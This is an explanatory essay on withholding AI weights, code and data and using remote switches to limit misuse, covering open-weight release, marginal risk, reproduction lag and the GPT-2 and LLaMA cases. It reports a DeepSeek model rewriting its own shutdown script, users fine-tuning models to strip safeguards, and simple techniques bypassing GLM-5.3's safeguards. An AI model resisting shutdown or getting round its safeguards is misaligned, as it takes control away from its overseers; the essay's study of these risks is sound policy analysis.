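# Withholding AI Models, Code and Data, and Keeping Remote Switches, to Limit Misuse

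## What can be withheld, and what can be switched off

An AI capability is something an artificial intelligence system can do, such as translate a text, steer a drone or find a security hole in a program. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve harmful purposes as readily as helpful ones. Two kinds of measures can keep a sensitive capability from people who would misuse it. A developer can withhold it by not publishing the model, method, code or training data. A manufacturer can sell a product but keep a remote switch, meaning any way to disable or limit the product after delivery. Many writers call this a "kill switch".

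Withholding a model, code or data works only before release, because nobody can take back copies that others have made. A supplier with a remote switch can also act after delivery, but only on systems it can still reach.

### The parts of an AI capability

Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data, which can be text, images, recordings or programs. The algorithm is the method of learning, and the code is the software that implements it. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. Training and running a large model take skilled staff and computing power, which in practice means specialised chips.

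An algorithm is an idea, so it spreads quickly. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Large modern models are harder to reproduce from a published description. Companies usually release a technical paper and a model card, a short document on the model's data and design, but according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), these are typically not enough to replicate the model.

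Code saves a newcomer engineering work but produces nothing without data and chips. Developers also often publish code without the settings that make it perform well. Training data also produce nothing on their own, although in a dangerous field a well-chosen collection may be the hardest thing to assemble.

A model's weights are the result of its training, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without knowing how it was built. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, but that access to the weights is the key to repurposing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of text models available for download were fine-tuned by users specifically to disable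 the safeguards.

Chips run whatever their owner loads, so they aren't tied to any particular capability. But they are physical and expensive, which makes them easier to count and control than files.

Skill is easy to overlook because nobody can download it. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes rebels in the Sahel who fly drones costing a few hundred dollars. A spokesman for a separatist group in Mali told the reporters that Ukrainians had given its members a 30-day course in 2023. About ten months later, the group's drone unit flew its first one-way attack drones in battle. Anyone could buy the hardware, so training seems to have been the scarcer resource, though groups can evidently also learn by practice, with some failures. JNIM, al Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out 187 of the 235 drone attacks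 that a conflict monitor counted there, and the reporters could not establish that it had benefited from the course. In one early attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs and neither exploded.

Models are more sensitive than most software, partly because a capable model can supply some of the skill a malicious user lacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes individuals running hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

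Developers release the parts in different combinations, and people call several of these combinations "open". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most models called "open source" are open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Access over the internet to a model on servers its maker controls | Use it on the maker's terms |
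| Open-weight model | The weights, usually with the code to run them | Run and alter it on their own machines, without the maker |
| Fully open model | Weights, training code, training data and documentation | Also rebuild it from scratch, if they have the computing power |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence terms, and the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, accepts detailed information about training data in place of the data themselves. That choice is still contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

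### Who counts as an irresponsible actor

An irresponsible actor is a person, group, company or state likely to use a capability to cause serious harm, or to use it with reckless disregard for such harm. Criminals are the least controversial example. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, using Claude to break into companies. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

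Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, has taken up AI. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members and found that both major factions used it for weapons support, tactical planning and post-mission reviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted one former fighter's reason: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Because this evidence comes from former members' memories, it is more reliable on what they used AI for than on how much it helped them.

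Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is an example of a reckless company if Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. It says some of the requests contained sensitive data, including live passwords and surveillance records. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has an interest in making this accusation, and it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

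In Anthropic's report, an operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after government offices in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and makers of military drones. The operator stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design. The manufacturer had kept that code private, but Russia seems to have obtained it anyway.

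The label is harder to apply where people disagree about the cause. Mali and Niger accuse Ukraine of supporting "illegal armed groups" in the region, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects the charge. If the separatists' account is right, Ukrainians trained them as a way to hurt Russian forces. Brundage and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They defined malicious use loosely, as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and conceded that readers could apply much of their analysis from various perspectives. Their example is a surveillance tool, which can help catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. Their definition also requires intent, so it would not cover a company that is merely careless. Any scheme for withholding or switching off therefore relies on someone with their own interests to decide who is irresponsible.

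### Before release and after delivery

Withholding can be partial. In a staged release, a developer publishes in steps and widens access only after checking the effects of the last step. A developer can also host a model so that outsiders can use it without getting the weights. Before training, a developer can use data filtering to remove selected material from the training set so that the model does not learn it. Governments can make some withholding compulsory through export controls, which legally require permission before a product or technology goes to a foreign country or person.

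Once a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of its influence over them. Copies spread across borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting risks as irreversible. Nobody can monitor the copies centrally. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can do little to enforce it against anonymous users.

A developer keeps more control over a model when it hosts the model itself. Anthropic could close the accounts behind the misuse it found because every request ran through its own service. But others can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and requires no access to its weights. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba.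 If the attribution is right, Alibaba used Claude's answers to gain part of what Anthropic had withheld.

Remote switches let suppliers control products that are in other people's hands. A drone or a vehicle may accept a command to stop. With offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it periodically receives a new signed permission, so the supplier can disable it by not sending one. Location verification checks whether a chip is where its export licence requires it to be, and the supplier can use the result to decide when to refuse the next permission.

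All of this requires a connection between supplier and product, or a product that cannot work for long without one. *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, a 2024 essay in The National Interest by Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis, describes a weapon with neither. Ukrainian forces wanted drones that Russian jamming could not stop. In the design the essay describes, a human operator picks the target, onboard software takes over the attack, and the drone then cuts its communications. This protects the drone from jamming, but it also means that even a responsible manufacturer can no longer send it commands.

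### The 2018 report on malicious use

The debate about withholding AI research took its present shape in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and AI companies including OpenAI. At the time, AI researchers published by default, often with source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold a finding, as computer security researchers withhold details of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it.

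One proposal is for researchers to assess, before publication, what would happen if a capability became widely available, and to decide how much to release on that basis. They can share anything from a vague description to a full package of code, trained model and tutorials. The less they share, the more skill and computing power another group needs to recreate the result. That difficulty reduces the risk of misuse, but it also slows research and obstructs legitimate users.

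For especially hazardous capabilities, the group suggested sharing within trusted circles. Members would have to meet conditions such as sound security routines or consent to random inspections, and could examine a capability together before deciding whether wider release was safe. The group also suggested central access, in which customers use a capability over the internet, subject to terms and speed limits, without seeing the underlying code. The appendix raised the possibility of AI chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off them without first deleting the original, a forerunner of today's proposals for control through hardware.

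Brundage and colleagues offered these as questions for research and acknowledged drawbacks. Developers might use misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Central access concentrates power in the organisations that provide it, and some workshop participants considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI. The group did not expect restrictions on code to succeed fully, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could resort to espionage. The theft of the drone vision software is an example. They thought restrictions more likely to work against less capable actors, provided that developers also made systems more secure and disclosed dangerous findings responsibly.

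A year later OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses, and researchers split over the decision. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced the split to differing beliefs. Some people fear misuse most, while others fear that a few wealthy laboratories and nations will control the technology. People also disagree about whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon, which would justify building habits of restraint early, and about whether restraint works. Whether it works depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information allow, and on reproduction lag, the time it takes for a new capability to become independently available to others.

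### The spoiler problem

If a careful developer withholds something and a careless one publishes the same thing, the careful developer gives up the benefits of publishing and gains little safety. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis, writing about lethal AI, call this the "spoiler problem", in which rogue states, non-state groups and unscrupulous new entrants exploit others' self-restraint. A small attack drone costs around $400, while some anti-tank missiles cost more than $200,000. Price therefore no longer keeps precision weapons out of most hands, which makes the guidance algorithm a natural thing to control. More than sixty countries endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI, but it and the treaty talks that followed offered few ways to enforce the rules.

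They proposed replacing self-restraint with compulsion. They wanted American export controls to cover advanced algorithms, and sanctions on irresponsible actors, including those in allied countries. As an immediate step, the president would bar federally funded researchers, contractors and grantees from sharing code for algorithms with potential combat uses unless the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, granted a waiver. Registered developers could still exchange ideas on a closed platform, which would also be open to countries that enforced comparable standards.

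This would bind only Americans and cooperative allies. A developer elsewhere could publish an equivalent algorithm the next day, so much of the spoiler problem would remain. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis don't claim it would solve the problem completely, but they expect it at least to slow adversaries and give friendly militaries time to adapt. Whether that justifies the harm to open research depends on how long the delay lasts.

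The existence of spoilers can also be used to argue for racing, on the grounds that if someone else will build the technology anyway, restraint only gives them the lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to a version of this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They see the rivalry between great powers as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each side prefers that both hold back and defects only for fear that the other will, so credible assurance can sustain an agreement. The reply is persuasive for governments that put survival first, but it doesn't apply to an extortion gang, which profits from a hacking tool whether or not anyone else has one.

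### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair programs before anyone attacks them, and attackers could use it to break in. The case is realistic: Anthropic does not offer its Claude Mythos models to the general public. The company, its suppliers and its regulators face a series of decisions:

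1. Would withholding the model reduce misuse, given the tools attackers already have and the time rivals need to catch up?
2. Should the company let anyone download the weights, and if so, at once or in stages?
3. How much of the method and code should its researchers publish?
4. Should the company filter material on attacks out of the training data, even if the model then becomes less useful to defenders, and should it keep the dataset private?
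5. If the model stays on the company's servers, who gets an account, and which requests should the company refuse or investigate?
6. Should the chips that run such models need a renewable permission, or prove where they are?
7. If a customer builds the model into a drone, a vehicle or a weapon, should that product carry a remote switch?
8. Who may use the switch, on what evidence, and what can a customer do about a mistake?

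## Working out whether withholding would reduce misuse

The company with the flaw-finding model has to begin by estimating how much secrecy would hinder attackers and how much it would hinder defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what such an estimate has to include. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2 in which OpenAI and its critics both drew comparisons with computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for telling a vendor about a flaw before making it public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, objected that a software flaw often stays secret for only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison needed checking, because publishing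 a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers for reasons particular to software.

### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare the harm that a publication makes easier with the harm that it helps people prevent. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a publication could increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

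On the attackers' side, much depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might work it out themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard that last possibility, although researchers often appeal to it and rival laboratories do sometimes make the same discovery at almost the same time. If everyone publishes because somebody else would, the whole field publishes, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

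Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some don't follow research at all. Others would need money, equipment or knowledge that the publication doesn't supply. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state agency with its own AI researchers may be above the zone, and a petty criminal who cannot run the code is below it.

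Which groups benefit depends on what the researchers publish. A new scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it. Code mostly helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves from the paper. Weights help groups that cannot afford to train a model. The company would therefore help many more potential attackers by publishing its flaw-finding model, including the weights, than by publishing a paper describing the method.

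Defenders gain from a publication only if it tells them something they did not know and can use. A warning is redundant when the danger is already obvious, and large technology companies such as Facebook may well have found the insight themselves. The benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how difficult and expensive it is to put in place. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but door locks have to be replaced one at a time, and changing people's habits can take even longer.

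### Why software flaws and dangerous biology give opposite answers

A software maker can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, since software contains a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Because secrecy therefore gives little protection and disclosure leads to a fix, Shevlane and Dafoe consider it reasonable to publish software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

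Publishing research that explains how to make a dangerous virus helps attackers a good deal and may give defenders nothing they can act on. Fewer attackers could make such a discovery unaided than could find a software flaw. Knowing more about a virus also does not guarantee protection from it, and scientists have still not found a vaccine against HIV, for example. Where a vaccine does exist, making it and getting it to people takes far longer than updating software. The case for publishing is stronger if scientists could develop an effective treatment for the disease in a reasonable time.

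Other fields fall somewhere between these two, or beyond them. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He came from computer security, where publishing such findings was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems all over the world. The case for secrecy is clearer for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone protect themselves against a nuclear attack.

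Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mainly of systems that imitate people. Criminals had used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can change that the way they would patch software, and few people would want to. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, because forgers can train their systems to fool it and checking every telephone call would require mass surveillance.

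A model that finds software flaws only partly fits this pattern. Each flaw it finds can be patched, which is a reason to publish the model. But publishing it would also spread the ability to find flaws, which no patch removes. Defenders would have to find and repair the flaws faster than attackers could use them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Even for a single flaw, how much withholding reduces misuse depends a good deal on the order of events. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The developers would have to reveal the flaws when they shipped the fixes, but word leaked before then. Many people feared that attackers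 with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), knew of no mass exploitation. That fits the usual view of software, since a fix existed and could spread quickly. But it is weak evidence that secrecy itself helped, because five days is a short time and the outcome may owe more to the fixes and large sites' precautions than to the period of silence.

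Publishing a fix can also inform attackers, because the change to the code points to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested this on the Firefox browser in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), using security fixes its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe could treat a fix that spread within weeks as quick, but a delay of weeks is a serious weakness if attackers can now produce an attack from the fix before users have it.

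### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centers on what attackers would have had anyway. It defines marginal risk as the added risk of intentional misuse from open-weight models, compared with closed models and existing technologies such as web search. Two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about its danger if they compare it with different things. A language model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but its answers may add little risk if the same information is on the public internet.

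Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with the same models.
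6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them in large quantities, and many of those models could run on a phone or laptop. But they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones.

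That second result is now out of date. It rested on explicit assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The Firefox attacks cast doubt on the latter assumption. The company should therefore work through the same six steps again with current evidence.

The method's authors acknowledge that it does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Several of them worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, though the method can produce results that count against openness, as it did in the image case.

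Another objection is that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one over many releases, even if each release looks acceptable alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, the risk after ten releases is about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer can always truthfully say that it is adding little risk.

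Some of Tse's co-authors work for Z.ai, which releases open-weight models, so the company has no obvious interest in exaggerating this problem. Tse and the co-authors recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which release is acceptable. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with the models available at a fixed date in the past, as well as with its current rivals. Following Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for the whole field would also reveal this trend.

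### How long it takes others to catch up

Reproduction lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because they have public release dates and anyone can test them. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two. Raschka (2026) did this with a general index of ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, 64 days before Kimi's weights were released in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

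Hacking ability is more relevant to the company than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could do to some that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

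The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, later measured its successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's earlier *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates the general gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates the gap, by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, as does *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests that was written some time after January 2025.

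| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months for the best open-weight model |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
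| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

For a model that finds software flaws, a lag of four to seven months seems a sensible starting point, though the true figure could be longer. The difference between public and private test results suggests that open-weight models may be further behind than their published scores indicate, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. All these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private. If the company does not offer its model to the public, rivals also have no outputs from which to distil it.

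The lag also differs between attackers. A spy who steals the weights has no lag. A criminal working alone may have to wait for a model that runs on affordable equipment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. Someone who rents computing power doesn't have to wait as long. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

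An average is also a poor guide to the next large advance. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic believes that an open-weight model soon did. It had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

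This is probably the best real example of what a delay can achieve. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They work for Anthropic, which made the decision and competes with Z.ai, and their count may include vulnerabilities that have not been fixed. Even so, five months was long enough for a lot of defensive work, but too short to justify treating the capability as contained.

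The lag depends partly on what other developers decide to release. Z.ai ended Anthropic's head start by publishing its weights. If Z.ai had withheld them too, attackers would have had to wait until another company released an equivalent model. A lag measured today therefore reflects developers' current release policies, and it could lengthen or shorten as those policies change.

### A worked example

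These considerations fit into a single sum. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in arbitrary units of harm and benefit.

Value of withholding = L(m − b) + D − s

L is the reproduction lag in months, m is the monthly harm that publication would cause, and b is the monthly benefit that the world loses without publication. D is the later harm avoided because defenders used the delay, for instance to repair software. s is the one-off cost of withholding, such as extra security and legal work.

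Let m = 5, b = 3 and s = 2, so that each month of delay has a net value of 2. If the lag is six months and defenders use it well (D = 4), withholding is worth 6 × 2 + 4 − 2 = 14. If rivals catch up after one month and defenders achieve little (D = 0.5), it is worth only 1 × 2 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.5.

The result changes when the benefit of publishing is greater than the harm. With m = 3 and b = 5, each month of delay causes a net loss of 2, so a longer lag makes withholding worse.

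| Case | L | m | b | D | s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, active defenders | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Short lag | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Benefit exceeds harm, long lag | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −10 |
| Benefit exceeds harm, short lag | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | −3.5 |
| Long lag, with access for trusted defenders | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 26 |

Withholding can still be right when b exceeds m, but only if defenders gain a great deal from the delay. In the six-month case, D would have to be more than 14. It might be that high if a short, intense effort could permanently repair the most dangerous flaws.

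The last row shows why a company might share a model with selected defenders. If they can use it during the delay, the world forgoes less, so b falls from 3 to 1 and the value of withholding rises from 14 to 26, even if D stays the same. D would probably rise too, since the defenders would have a better tool.

Nobody knows m precisely, and this uncertainty favours a temporary delay because publication can't be undone. Suppose m is equally likely to be 1 or 9, b is 3 and the lag is six months. Leaving D and s aside, withholding for all six months is worth 12 on average. Now suppose one month of testing reveals the true value of m, and the developer then publishes if it is 1. The first month of withholding is worth 2 on average. The other five are worth 30 if m is 9 and nothing if m is 1, or 15 on average, which brings the total to 17. This works only if the developer does the tests and is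 willing to publish when the results are reassuring.

The sum leaves out some of the strongest objections to secrecy, such as the power that withholding gives to whoever keeps the model, unless someone finds a way to count that power in b or s. It also treats m and b as constant, though the harm may be greatest just after release, before defenders have adapted.

### When several people hold the same secret

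So far the company has been deciding alone, but often several groups have the same dangerous knowledge, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

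The problem arises even if everyone means well. Each person's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error, and the person who publishes tends to be the one who overestimates it most. If each of N holders publishes independently with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten holders who each have a 90% chance of correctly deciding not to publish, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

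This calculation assumes that the ten groups decide independently. If they all rely on the same evidence and always reach the same conclusion, the chance is only 10%. Real groups probably fall between full independence and full agreement, since researchers in one field read the same papers but work for different employers.

This also changes the worked example. If the company is one of ten holders, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine publishes. If we assume that anyone who publishes does so at once, the company then loses 2 and achieves nothing by withholding. In the other 39% of cases, it gets the full value of 14, so withholding is worth about 4 on average.

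Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The holders can talk to one another and pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can reason as a sensible bidder does at an auction, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. A holder's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, and their decisions are evidence that publishing is a mistake. A holder can also defer to the group, for instance by accepting a majority vote or leaving the decision to an institution with the authority to make it.

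How cautious each holder should be depends on how many holders there are. Suppose that there are ten, that publishing would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each holder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.78. Each holder then has about a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing is beneficial, and if they all act on their estimates, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish. To reduce that chance to 10%, each would have to publish only if the estimated benefit were above about 0.8, instead of above zero.

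The same rule can lead to the opposite error. Suppose publishing would really do 1 unit of good. With ten holders, somebody will almost certainly meet the higher threshold and publish, so the extra caution does very little harm. But a lone holder who wrongly believes that nine others have the same knowledge, and applies the same threshold, has only a 60% chance of publishing, compared with 90% under the ordinary rule. People who keep a discovery secret often can't tell how many others have made it, so they can easily be too cautious or not cautious enough.

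Giving everyone a veto also produces too much caution. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful and harmless paper, and each wrongly objects with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. If publication instead needs six votes out of ten, the chance of a wrong decision is below 0.2% whether the paper is harmful or harmless, provided that the reviewers' errors are independent. In practice, reviewers would share some blind spots, and each additional reviewer is another person who could leak the secret.

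## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A developer that expects secrecy to reduce misuse usually gains most by withholding the weights. Before deciding, the developer can test the model without the filters it has when it runs as a service, fine-tune it to find out the worst it can do, and then compare the result with models that anyone can already download. After that, it can publish the weights, widen access in stages, or keep the weights private. Two early cases, GPT-2 and LLaMA, showed developers what can go wrong when they release a model gradually or selectively.

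### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to automate fake news, impersonation and spam. So it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the version with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

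OpenAI and its partners used those nine months to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the August version's 6.72. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to serve their ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

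Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the critics were right. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI could observe only a fraction of what people did with it. GPT-2's weakness seems the better explanation, since two master's students published their own version in August and no wave of misuse followed.

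Meta instead restricted who could get the weights. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. In mid-March a Stanford group spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. Two US senators criticised Meta's precautions in June, and in July the company let almost anyone download the next generation, Llama 2.

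Giving weights to a large group of approved people is close to publishing them, because a single dishonest or careless recipient can leak them. A developer that wants to be able to reverse a stage of the release has to keep the weights on its own servers during that stage.

### Testing what a downloader would have

When a model runs on its developer's servers, separate filters can check the requests and answers, but the published weights don't include those filters. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A developer that tested only the hosted version would have underestimated how often the model does this without filters.

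With the filters turned off, a model still has the refusals it learned in training, but a determined user can train those away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI accounted for this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. Until then, developers usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, a measure that applies only to the version they publish. OpenAI's researchers instead fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

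The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Shevlane and Dafoe placed this kind of attacker in the "Goldilocks zone". The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it could run commands on a computer.

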